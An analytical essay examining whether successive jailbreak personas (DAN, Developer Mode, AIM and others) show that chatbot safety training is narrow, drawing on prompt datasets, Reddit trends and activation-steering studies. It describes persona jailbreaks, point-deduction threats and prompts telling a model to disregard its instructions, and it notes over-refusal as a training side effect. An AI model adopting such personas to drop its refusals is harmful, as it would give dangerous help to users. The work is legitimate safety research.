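# Patched Jailbreak Personas as Evidence of Narrow Safety Training

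## Persona prompts, safety training and patches

A jailbreak prompt is a text that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many early ones relied on role-play. The user told the chatbot to become a named character, or enter a named mode, that was supposedly free of the chatbot's rules, and then asked that character the forbidden question. A reusable prompt of this kind is a named persona prompt. The best-known one, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), circulated among ChatGPT users from December 2022. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, blocked the prompt, users wrote new versions and characters, and the cycle repeated.

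One interpretation of that cycle is that safety training is narrow, meaning that when developers train a model to resist one persona, it does not learn to resist the next. Whether the history supports this interpretation depends on several details, starting with how a chatbot learns to refuse requests.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the developer feeds a large language model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well what comes next. Predicting well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story about two colleagues who want the same job. To continue it, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore leaves a model able to write as many different characters, and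 nothing in it favours a polite and careful one.

A prompt alone can make such a model act as a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers in 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made another helpful reply the likely continuation. Developers now also change the model's weights, in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind of response more likely.

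The result of post-training is the assistant character, the helpful, rule-following speaker that users meet by default. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training refines this one character out of the many that pretraining made available, although they are unsure how complete that account is.

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its plainest form it is more imitation. The developer takes a set of ordinary requests with ordinary answers and mixes in harmful requests, each with a refusal as the target reply. In the notation of *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training then minimises

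$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

where $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ its refusal, $x_b$ is a benign request and $y_a$ its answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the target reply a lower probability. The developer picks $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. A higher value puts more weight on refusing and may cost usefulness.

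*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing work from 2023, reports that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The usual side effect is over-refusal, where the model also turns down harmless requests that merely sound risky. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats over-refusal as the downside of what it calls a substantial gain in robustness against harmful requests.

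"Refusal training" covers several methods. One trains the model to refuse even after its reply has opened agreeably, and another trains it on chains of reasoning that justify the decision to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared plain fine-tuning, the reasoning version and a preference-based method on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. The choice of method changed how the model computed a refusal internally, and no method had all three properties they wanted: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They warn against treating any of these methods as a reliable defence. A result about one model's refusals may therefore not hold for a model trained differently, and the exact training recipes of commercial chatbots are mostly private.

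*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that standard post-training computes its loss only on the assistant's words and uses the user's words only as context. This motivates the hypothesis of character-bound safety, which holds that refusal training teaches how the assistant character behaves, so its effect weakens when a persona prompt has the model play someone else.

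### One prompt, any question

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak attempt into an exploit, the text that gets around the model's training, and a payload, the harmful request. Someone who asks a forbidden question directly sends a payload with no exploit. A named persona prompt is an exploit with a blank for the payload. Once it works, it tends to work for many payloads, and people with no skill at writing such prompts can use it. Part of the paper's data came from JailbreakChat, a website that collected these prompts in 2023 and let users vote on whether they still worked.

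*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest early collection, with 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which it identifies 1,405 as jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. The paper's central observation is that a model can refuse a question asked alone and then answer it in detail when a jailbreak prompt accompanies it. In such a case, the model's training on that topic works in the ordinary setting but fails when the prompt is added.

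Shen and colleagues also mapped their prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary requests about games, players and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to act as a virtual character. A ban on role-play broad enough to catch every persona prompt would also block a lot of harmless fiction. Developers who want to avoid over-refusal therefore have a reason to target particular prompts, regardless of how well models generalize.

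### What a patch changes

A patch is any change by a developer that stops a known prompt from working. Developers can make the change in several places, and what we can infer about the model depends heavily on where they make it.

The developer can change the weights, typically by adding the offending prompts to the refusal-training data, and release a new snapshot, a dated and fixed version of the model. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is expensive, so its safety training often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more. Users can easily miss the change. According to *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's documentation in November 2023 listed the plain name of its GPT-3.5 model as pointing to the June snapshot and due to point to the November one from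 11 December. A program that called the model by that name would get different weights from that date.

A faster route is to change the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. The best-documented case, which did not involve jailbreaks, came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, then restored the previous model, which took about another 24 hours. A system-prompt change may also reach only some users. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* explains that updates to the prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside programs call the model. A persona prompt could therefore stop working in an app while still working through the API.

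Finally, developers can add filters. An input classifier is a separate model that screens prompts before the chatbot answers, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. Piet and colleagues see an advantage in small classifiers because developers can retrain them much more often than the chatbot. Frequent retraining matters because prompts change over time. When they trained a detector on the first month of their data and never updated it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. In their main comparison, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at one in a thousand harmless prompts.

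These changes all look the same to a user, whose prompt worked yesterday and is refused today, but they differ in what we can learn from them about narrow training. A new snapshot that resists DAN is evidence about what refusal training taught the model, whereas a filter that catches DAN is not, since the model behind it may be as susceptible as before.

Outsiders rarely learn which change the developer made. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, wrote of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that "when and how these models are updated over time is opaque". When many known jailbreak prompts stopped working on a later snapshot, Shen and colleagues could only hypothesize an "undisclosed safeguard". OpenAI conceded in 2025 that it had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update and had said too little about the changes in its release notes. Willison (2025), a software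 developer and blogger, got the wording of the system prompt from a well-known jailbreaker who had copies from before and after the fix.

OpenAI promised to communicate better, but disclosure remains limited. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to the snapshot behind ChatGPT on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026 in nearly identical words, without describing how the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt for each current model but leaves other versions unpublished, including those for chats with web search. OpenAI's changelog does disclose that separate monitoring checks some of GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent and can stop a conversation for review, so a refusal might also come from that monitoring.

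### Attack success rate and its baseline

Since the change itself is usually hidden, researchers measure its effects. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden questions that a model answers when the user attaches a given prompt. It needs to be compared with the baseline ASR, the share of the same questions that the model answers with no prompt attached.

Suppose a tester has 50 forbidden questions. The model answers 5 of them when asked plainly, so the baseline attack success rate (ASR) is 10%. With a persona prompt in front, it answers 40, so the prompt raises the ASR by 70 percentage points, to 80%. The developer then ships an update, and the model answers 8 questions with the prompt (16%) and still 5 without it. The update has removed most of the prompt's effect without changing the baseline, so it looks like a patch against that prompt or prompts like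 it. If the baseline had also dropped to zero, a general tightening would be the better guess.

An attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading on its own. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5's March 2023 snapshot, using 390 questions in 13 categories from OpenAI's usage policy. The average ASR was 68.5%, compared with a baseline of 41.0% without the prompts. The effect varied widely by category. The prompts raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7% for questions about illegal activity, but lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% for political lobbying, because the model declined to write campaign emails when playing some of the more single-minded characters. The average therefore mixes real failures with answers to questions that the model rarely refused anyway.

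The figures also depend on what counts as an answer. Shen and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it did what the question asked, so a general description of a type of attack, without the steps, was a failure. A looser rule would raise every figure.

The researchers ran OpenAI's moderation tool as a filter on GPT-3.5's responses, and it cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of 68.5% by 9.1 percentage points. Two other companies' safeguards cut it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. Against the most effective prompt, the moderation tool cut the ASR by 43.1 points.

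### Four kinds of variant

After a patch come the variants, meaning later prompts that users derive from a blocked one. People tend to talk about "new versions of DAN" as if these were all one thing, but they differ in what their success or failure can show:

- The same character, reworded. DAN is still DAN, with the same freedoms, in different sentences.
- The same character with added devices, for instance threats against the chatbot or a score that drops each time it refuses.
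- A new character in similar wording. The name and backstory change while much of the old text stays.
- A new character in new wording, which shares with the blocked prompt only the idea of a speaker without rules.

If a reworded DAN prompt still jailbreaks the model, the patch depended on phrasing. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a different character. Adding a threat or a scoring scheme makes the result harder to interpret, because the addition alone may cause the jailbreak. Testing whether protection generalizes across characters requires a held-out character, one absent from the data the developer used to train or patch the model.

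Testing a new character in wording similar to the patched prompt is most informative when the jailbreak succeeds, because the patch was then probably tied to the old character. If the jailbreak fails, the result is ambiguous, since a filter may have recognised the leftover sentences. Testing a new character in new wording is most informative when the jailbreak fails. Little of the old text remains for a phrase-matcher to catch, so a refusal suggests broader protection, in the model or in a more general classifier. If the jailbreak succeeds, the patch could have been tied to the old name or to the old text, and the result doesn't show which.

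Existing data are rarely sorted this way. Shen and colleagues grouped their prompts by text similarity, counting the edits needed to turn one into another, and the groups do not correspond to individual characters. "DAN" is among the ten most distinctive keywords in four of the eleven largest groups, and another group's keywords include at least two characters, AIM and UCAR. Outsiders also do not see the training data. A persona that was public in 2023 may well be in the data for any later model, so whether it counts as held out is often a guess.

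When a developer trained a model to refuse under one persona, did the model also get better at refusing under personas it had not seen in training, or did the patch protect against little more than that persona, and perhaps only that wording of it?

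## DAN and the personas that followed it, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT's users ran loose versions of that test within weeks of the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022. Vice reported in February 2023 that people had been using role-play to get prohibited answers since December 2022. One early prompt had ChatGPT pretend to be a "superintelligent AI" who helps a villain, for instance with shoplifting. DAN dates from the same period. Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, credits the original prompt to the Reddit user u/walkerspider.

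DAN's exact starting date is hard to determine. The earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues collected dates from 8 January 2023, on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. But they found fewer than ten jailbreak prompts of any kind from December 2022, so DAN was probably invented before it appeared in their data.

Some early jailbreaks did not rely on a character. Gorrell describes "Ranti", a prompt older than DAN 5.0 that asked for a lecture on OpenAI's content policy followed by an unrestricted answer. Other users built hypotheticals in which only a racial slur could prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI therefore had to respond to several kinds of attack at once, and a change aimed at one of them could have accidentally weakened DAN or left it working.

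### February 2023

u/SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on Reddit on 4 February 2023. The number implies earlier versions, though neither Vice nor Gorrell dates them. The new prompt kept the DAN character and added a threat. DAN starts with 35 "tokens" (game points, not the word pieces used to measure text length), loses 4 each time it refuses on ethical grounds, and ceases to exist when they run out, at the ninth refusal. SessionGloomy claimed this could "scare" ChatGPT into saying almost anything.

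DAN 5.0 is thus the same character with an added device, so even its successes can't show how ChatGPT treated a held-out character.

It is also unclear how well the prompt worked. The author's evidence was screenshots and sample outputs. One output endorsed violence and discrimination, a clear breach of policy, but another argued that the Earth looks purple from space, which is merely false. Gorrell estimated that twice as many Reddit comments reported failure as claimed success. When Gorrell tried it, ChatGPT readily took on the role and once seemed frightened by the threat, but it would not help steal candy from a gas station. ChatGPT also played DAN for Motherboard's reporters, but it refused to produce the worst word DAN knew or to reveal a government secret, adding both times that this held "even as DAN".

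These failures are more informative than the screenshots. A filter that recognised the prompt would presumably have stopped the exchange before any role-play began. Here the model adopted the character and still refused, so at least some of its refusal training seems to have carried over to a speaker other than the assistant. We would not expect this if safety training were strictly bound to the assistant character. The evidence is limited, though, to two testers and a handful of requests, one of which (the government secret) the model could not have fulfilled anyway. OpenAI may also have already trained the model on earlier DAN prompts, in which case DAN was not a held-out character. ChatGPT's replies also vary between attempts, so a prompt can fail in one chat and succeed in another. That is a good reason to ask each question several times, as Shen and colleagues later did.

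On 7 February, three days after DAN 5.0, users posted both DAN 6.0 and SAM, short for "Simple DAN". DAN 6.0 kept the name, but Vice's account doesn't make clear whether it was DAN reworded or DAN with different devices. SAM probably counts as a new character in similar wording, although given its name it would be fair to call it DAN reworded. Vice also mentions PACO ("Personalized Assistant Computer Operations") and "Based", which are new characters by name, but gives neither their wording nor their success rates, so they can't help decide whether a patch against DAN protected ChatGPT from other personas.

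The creator of DAN 6.0 told Motherboard that he wrote jailbreaks because he disliked the political biases he saw in ChatGPT, wanted to help programmers by exposing its failures, and wanted to remind people that there is always a way around restrictive rules. He could have had any of these motives even if DAN 5.0 still worked. DAN 6.0 came three days after DAN 5.0, which gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI had patched the earlier version, though people often take a new version number as a sign of a patch.

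### What OpenAI said and what users inferred

Vice described an arms race in which users wrote a new DAN each time OpenAI caught up. It reported that OpenAI appeared, from ChatGPT's behavior, to have added more filters as of Tuesday, 7 February. OpenAI declined to comment.

If OpenAI did change something that week, it is unlikely to have been the model's weights. Piet and colleagues observe that safety training often lags new jailbreaks by months, and this fix would have arrived in three days. OpenAI could have added a filter or edited the system prompt that quickly, but neither change would be evidence of whether refusal training generalizes. OpenAI may also have changed nothing, and users may have mistaken ordinary variation between chats for a patch.

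Outsiders learned little more from OpenAI later in 2023. Shen and colleagues write that the company released more capable versions of ChatGPT "with enhanced security features" in June, September and November. The OpenAI announcements they cite for those months have titles about function calling (which lets a model use outside programs), ChatGPT's new ability to see, hear and speak, and new models and products for developers. None of the titles mentions jailbreaks. The researchers disclosed their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations. When they submitted the paper, they had recorded an acknowledgement only from LMSYS, the group that released the open chatbot Vicuna.

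The claim that the fixes were shallow goes back to the same week. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Motherboard that safety measures applied after training are "inherently limited". He argued that if a developer trains a model on toxic text, it will be hard to keep the model from reproducing what it learned. The alternative, selecting the training data more carefully, costs far more. His argument plausibly explains why DAN could exist at all, since the material that a persona prompt draws out is already in the model. It doesn't settle whether safety training generalizes from one persona to another, because a model could hold any amount of toxic text and still learn to withhold it in every role.

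### The prompts of 2023

For the rest of 2023, the best record is the data set that Shen and colleagues published at a 2024 computer-security conference. They gathered prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open data sets. For most sources, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the people who shared it had tagged it that way or posted it in a place devoted to jailbreaks. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). The 1,405 jailbreak prompts include every method that users tried, and Shen and colleagues did not separate the named persona prompts from the rest.

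Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific user, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts between February and October 2023 and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To see which prompts descended from which, the researchers compared every pair of texts and linked two prompts if their similarity exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This kept roughly 4,500 of nearly a million possible links (0.457%). A clustering algorithm then sorted the prompts into 131 groups, which the paper calls communities, with many links inside each group and few between groups. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the total doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm, though the 0.5 threshold is more of a judgement call.

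About nine in ten communities were tiny, with prompts shared by an average of two accounts across two sources for 42 days. The larger ones reached 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how well the prompts worked, because users copy and adapt a prompt that works and drop one that doesn't.

The table below lists the eleven communities that had nine or more prompts, in order of their earliest prompt. For each, it gives names or other informative words from the community's ten most distinctive keywords. The paper prints keywords in lower case, so reading some of them as characters' names is a guess.

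| Earliest prompt (2023) | Latest prompt (2023) | Average length in tokens | Names or telling words among the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 11 October | 426 | DAN, DUDE |
| 8 January | 20 August | 454 | BetterDAN, NRAF |
| 8 February | 15 November | 934 | Developer Mode |
| 10 February | 20 October | 1,122 | DAN, Lucy |
| 16 February | 6 September | 496 | PersonGPT, AntiGPT |
| 28 February | 7 May | 850 | DAN |
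| 9 March | 29 November | 647 | DAN, Morty, "evil twin" |
| 11 March | 7 December | 514 | AIM, UCAR, RayX, Djinn |
| 3 April | 9 September | 328 | Anarchy, AlphaBreak |
| 28 May | 18 December | 1,050 | "rpg", "player" |
| 16 August | 17 December | 588 | "user", "response", "explicit" |

The researchers named the communities by hand, calling the one built on the original DAN "Basic" and the Developer Mode one "Advanced". Developer Mode first appeared in their data on 8 February, the day after DAN 6.0 and SAM. Its prompts claim that OpenAI has a special mode and that the user has switched it on, more than they ask the chatbot to become someone else. They also tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, mislead it about its own knowledge, and demand an answer to everything. The average Developer Mode prompt is 934 tokens, more than twice as long as the average DAN prompt.

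Developer Mode is the clearest early case of a jailbreak that combined a new character (strictly, a new mode) with new wording. It still does not establish that the training was narrow, because either the new name or the new text could explain its success, and nobody has shown that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT against DAN by 8 February.

AIM followed a month later. It belongs to the same community as UCAR, RayX and Djinn, which suggests that users kept one template and changed the names. If so, these were new characters in similar wording, and if UCAR had worked after OpenAI patched AIM, that would have been good evidence that the protection was narrow. But using this case as evidence requires knowing when and how OpenAI patched AIM, which OpenAI did not announce.

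By 11 March, eight of the eleven large communities had appeared, all within nine weeks. Patches could have driven this burst, with users inventing a new character whenever an old one failed, but a large crowd trying different ideas at the same time would have produced a similar pattern.

### Communities of text and communities of character

The algorithm compared texts, so the eleven communities are not eleven personas, and counting how many of them persisted after a patch would be misleading.

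The four communities with DAN among their keywords have average lengths from 426 to 1,122 tokens. The way edit-based similarity works may explain some of this scatter. Its usual definition is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns text $a$ into text $b$, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the texts. Suppose that a user takes a 426-token DAN prompt and adds threats, rules and examples until it reaches 1,122 tokens, without altering a word of the original. Getting from one to the other takes 696 insertions, so the similarity is 1 − 696/1,122, or about 0.38. This is below the threshold, and the algorithm would not link the two prompts directly, although one contains the whole of the other. (A chain of intermediate versions could still connect them, and some definitions penalise differences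 in length less.) The same character with added devices can therefore land in a separate community simply because the devices are long.

The method also merges kinds of variant that should be kept separate. Shen and colleagues describe the Basic community's strategy as simply turning ChatGPT into DAN and repeating that DAN need not follow the rules. Yet the prompt they identify as most typical of the community includes a points scheme that starts at 10, subtracts 5 for each refusal and adds 5 for each answer in character. The scheme closely resembles the one in DAN 5.0, and "tokens" is among the community's keywords, which suggests that descendants of DAN 5.0 make up a good part of the group. If "dude" is a character's name, the community also includes a new character in similar wording. The community therefore combines at least two of the four kinds of variant, and probably three.

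Some communities may not be about characters. "Exception" rests on a claim that the conversation is exempt from the AI's usual ethical rules, and "Guidelines" replaces the developer's instructions with new ones. A model that resists DAN but is vulnerable to one of these has a weakness, though not necessarily one related to personas.

### Longer prompts and the end of the DAN community

Shen and colleagues report that the average length of jailbreak prompts rose from month to month in 2023 and peaked in June, September and November, the same months as the updates described above. Each update may have blocked the existing prompts, and users may have responded by adding devices.

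This is plausible, but three matching peaks are weak evidence for it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate list of OpenAI's major releases, compiled from the company's official notes, with entries for March, May, July, September and November 2023. With June included, releases fell in half the months of that year, so a peak had a good chance of falling in the same month as an update.

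Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites such as FlowGPT, where users publish prompts for others to run, supplied more than 75%. Two of the later large communities appeared only on FlowGPT. Some of the increase in prompt length may therefore come from a new group of authors with different habits. Across the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, the correlation between length and attack success rate was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant.

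The Basic community's last prompt dates from 11 October 2023, 276 days after its first. The researchers suggest that continued patching may have ended the community. Using this date as the end of DAN has several problems.

One family of wording stopped in October, but DAN continued elsewhere. A community with DAN and Lucy among its keywords lasted until 20 October, and the one with DAN and the "evil twin" lasted until 29 November.

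The timing also doesn't fit a patch to the model well. In the researchers' tests, known jailbreak prompts worked about as well on OpenAI's June snapshot as on its March one. They lost most of their effectiveness only on the 6 November snapshot, almost four weeks after the last Basic prompt. OpenAI could have changed the ChatGPT app before it changed the snapshots it offered to developers, but the evidence includes no announcement of this.

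Each latest date in the data set is the last time someone shared a new prompt in the sources the researchers monitored. One of those sources, JailbreakChat, stopped updating after May 2023. People can also keep using an old prompt for months without posting another version.

Some users hid their prompts on purpose. The Anarchy community took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, and the researchers found Discord comments explicitly asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Prompts like these are useful for testing generalization. A persona that circulated for months in a private channel is less likely to be in a developer's patch data than DAN, which was in the news by February 2023, so it is closer to a held-out character.

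### Talk of personas on Reddit, to 2025

Shen and colleagues' collection stops in December 2023. A different kind of record covers the next two years, tracking how much people talked about jailbreaking. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts made between 1 December 2022 and 30 November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum about the chatbot.

The topics came from a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned to describe each post with 4 features out of a fixed set of 128. A language model named each feature, then judged three times whether each post matched it, and the majority decided. The features included "jailbreak prompts or techniques" and, separately, "jailbreaking via DAN or personas". Persona jailbreaks got their own topic without anyone telling the method to look for them, which is some indication of how prominent they were.

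The table gives the share of all posts that matched these two topics and four others that help interpret them. The early figure is for January 2023, except for the two jailbreaking topics, where it is for their peak month.

| Topic | Early share of posts | Share in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts or techniques | 3.8% (March 2023) | 0.4% |
| Jailbreaking via DAN or personas | 2.0% (March 2023) | 0.3% |
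| D&D and role-playing games | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Censorship or content policy restrictions | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers | 1.7% | 2.8% |

A post can match both jailbreaking topics, so their shares can't be added together. Both shares fell by more than 80%, but Dai and colleagues mark only the fall in "jailbreak prompts or techniques" as statistically significant, not the fall in the persona topic. Their test fits a straight line to each topic's share and checks whether the line rises or falls by at least 10%. If a topic peaks early, the line starts at the peak. They note that straight lines describe short surges poorly, and a craze that grows in one season and then fades is a short surge. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that discussion of personas held steady.

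These figures support the chronology of early 2023. Posts about DAN and other personas peaked in March 2023, the month in which the eighth of the eleven large communities appeared. The two data sets overlap because Shen and colleagues also drew on r/ChatGPT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated sources. The subject never quite disappeared. A share of 0.3% comes to about 11 posts a month at the forum's average volume of 125 posts a day, though some of those may only be reminiscences about DAN.

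The decline in posts about personas does not show that personas stopped working. In the programming row, posts fell by about two thirds, and hardly anyone would infer that ChatGPT had stopped writing code. Dai and colleagues interpret a topic's share as a measure of what users find worth posting about, which depends on novelty and strong feeling. Users therefore have little reason to post about a familiar trick, even if it still works.

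Posts can also move elsewhere. The specialised forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak gained 12,800 members in its first six months, according to Shen and colleagues, and by late 2023 most new jailbreak prompts were on websites. Dai and colleagues suggest a similar migration to explain why posts about particular uses of ChatGPT declined. Their data set also leaves out deleted and removed posts, so stricter moderation of jailbreak posts would lower the numbers even if users were as interested as ever. Because the measure is a share, a surge of posts on a new subject could lower it too, but the researchers found that the forum's overall volume did not follow the trends in the topics that changed.

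The last two rows make it less likely that ChatGPT had simply become more permissive. If it had, users would have had less need for personas, and complaints about restrictions should have fallen as well. They held roughly steady, and complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers rose somewhat, though neither change was statistically significant. So in late 2025 people were still annoyed by refusals but posted about DAN much less. Effective patches would produce that pattern, but so would boredom with an old trick or a move to other forums, and post counts can't separate these causes.

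The paper's series ends on 30 November 2025, and Dai and colleagues continue the analysis on a website they update daily with new posts.

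## The case that safety is tied to the assistant character

Post counts and prompt collections don't explain why new jailbreak personas kept appearing. The most direct explanation is that safety is tied to the assistant character. If refusing is part of how that character behaves, a prompt that replaces it with another character also removes the refusals, and a patch against one replacement may have no effect on the others.

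### One speaker among many

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as role-playing one of the many speakers in its training text. Hidden text before the conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script in that role. The user also writes some of the script, so they can lead the model into a role its designers never intended.

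Shanahan and colleagues think of a chatbot's character as a spread of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user has it reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. On this view, a jailbreak doesn't reveal a true self behind the assistant, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM", and the polite assistant is a role just as DAN is.

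Marks and colleagues add an account of training. Pretraining leaves the model with many hypotheses about the assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and each training example counts as evidence about which is right. In Bayesian terms,

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about the assistant's character, $x$ is the user's message and $y$ is the reply that the developer trains the model to give. A refusal raises the weight of every hypothesis on which the assistant would refuse $x$. To predict what a chatbot will do, they recommend asking "What would the Assistant do?"

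The argument about patches is an inference from these premises, and neither work tests it. Most of the speakers that a model learns in pretraining have no habit of refusing, and developers teach refusals almost entirely in the replies of one speaker, the assistant. The model therefore learns that the assistant refuses. This is still true when a prompt has the model speak as DAN, but it is irrelevant to what DAN would say, much as a reader who knows that the vicar in a novel never swears can infer little about how the sailor talks. A patch built from DAN prompts and refusals teaches the model that the assistant does not become DAN, but nothing about what AIM or Lucy would do.

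The premises are weakest for refusals, because refusal training is a form of fine-tuning. Shanahan and colleagues write about models before fine-tuning, and they say its effect on their metaphor is unclear.

### The transfer ratio

In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) give each persona prompt $p$ its own attack success rate, $\text{ASR}(p)$. Their ideal chatbot is about as likely to reply safely under any persona as under none, and they train models toward that ideal.

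Let $S$ be the set of characters in a patch and $H$ a set of held-out characters. The transfer ratio compares how far the ASR falls in each:

$$T = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H}\Delta(c)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S}\Delta(c)}, \qquad \Delta(c) = \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}(c) - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}(c)$$

If safety is strictly tied to the assistant character, $T$ should be about 0. If the tie is a matter of degree, protection could spread to characters that resemble the patched ones, weakening as the resemblance decreases.

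Suppose a developer patches three characters, and a tester asks 100 forbidden questions under each of them and under four held-out characters. The baseline attack success rate (ASR) is 5% before and after the patches. All the numbers are invented.

| Character | ASR before | ASR after | Fall (points) | Fall divided by 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three patched characters (average) | 80% | 10% | 70 | 1.00 |
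| Held out: another rule-free AI | 78% | 43% | 35 | 0.50 |
| Held out: the chatbot's "evil twin" | 82% | 54% | 28 | 0.40 |
| Held out: a smuggler in a novel | 70% | 63% | 7 | 0.10 |
| Held out: a medieval alchemist | 66% | 66% | 0 | 0.00 |

The held-out characters fall by 17.5 points on average, so $T$ is 0.25. But $T$ would be 0.45 with only the first two held-out characters and 0.05 with only the last two. The graded form fits all three results, so it predicts very little until someone specifies in advance how similar each held-out character is to the patched ones.

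Noise, low starting rates and a general rise in refusals can also distort the ratio. If we treat the two runs of 100 questions as independent, a fall of 7 points is about one standard error, so the smuggler gives no real evidence of transfer. A character that starts at 30% can fall by only 25 points before it reaches the baseline, so its share could not exceed about 0.36 even under perfect protection. A fair test therefore needs held-out characters that start about as high as the patched ones. If the baseline falls as well, the tester should first subtract the baseline from every ASR, because otherwise a general rise in refusals will look like transfer between characters.

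### What role prompts change inside a model

The argument rests on two claims, that changing a model's character weakens its refusals and that a patch against one persona doesn't work against others. The first claim has a good deal of support.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how role prompts change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 275 roles, they generated 1,200 replies and averaged the activations over the replies in which the model took on the role. The averages differed most in how closely the character resembled the default assistant, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant end and bards and ghosts near the other. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role's activations to the assistant's. One of the models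 had a public version from before post-training, and its main directions of variation were nearly identical to those of the post-trained version, which supports the claim that post-training selects from characters that already exist.

The researchers then ran 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received only the question. Pushing the activations toward the assistant's end of the axis reduced the harmful replies. A gentler method, which intervenes only when a reply drifts below a floor set near the assistant's typical value, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in two of the models without hurting those models' scores on tests of general ability.

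We would expect this if persona jailbreaks work by moving the model away from the assistant. But roughly two fifths of the harmful replies remained even though the model stayed within the assistant's usual range on the axis, so something else must contribute. The prompts also differ from DAN, which is supposed to answer anything. Each prompt casts the model as somebody with a reason to help with a particular kind of harm, such as an eco-extremist asked about sabotage.

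*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, which added a "compliant persona" direction to a Llama model's activations. The refusal rate on a 313-prompt safety benchmark fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the replies were degenerate, so the intervention damaged more than the model's refusals. Removing the direction in the later layers brought the refusal rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Undoing an intervention is expected to undo its effect, but its success this late in the computation shows that the model still had what it needed to refuse and that the persona had blocked its use.

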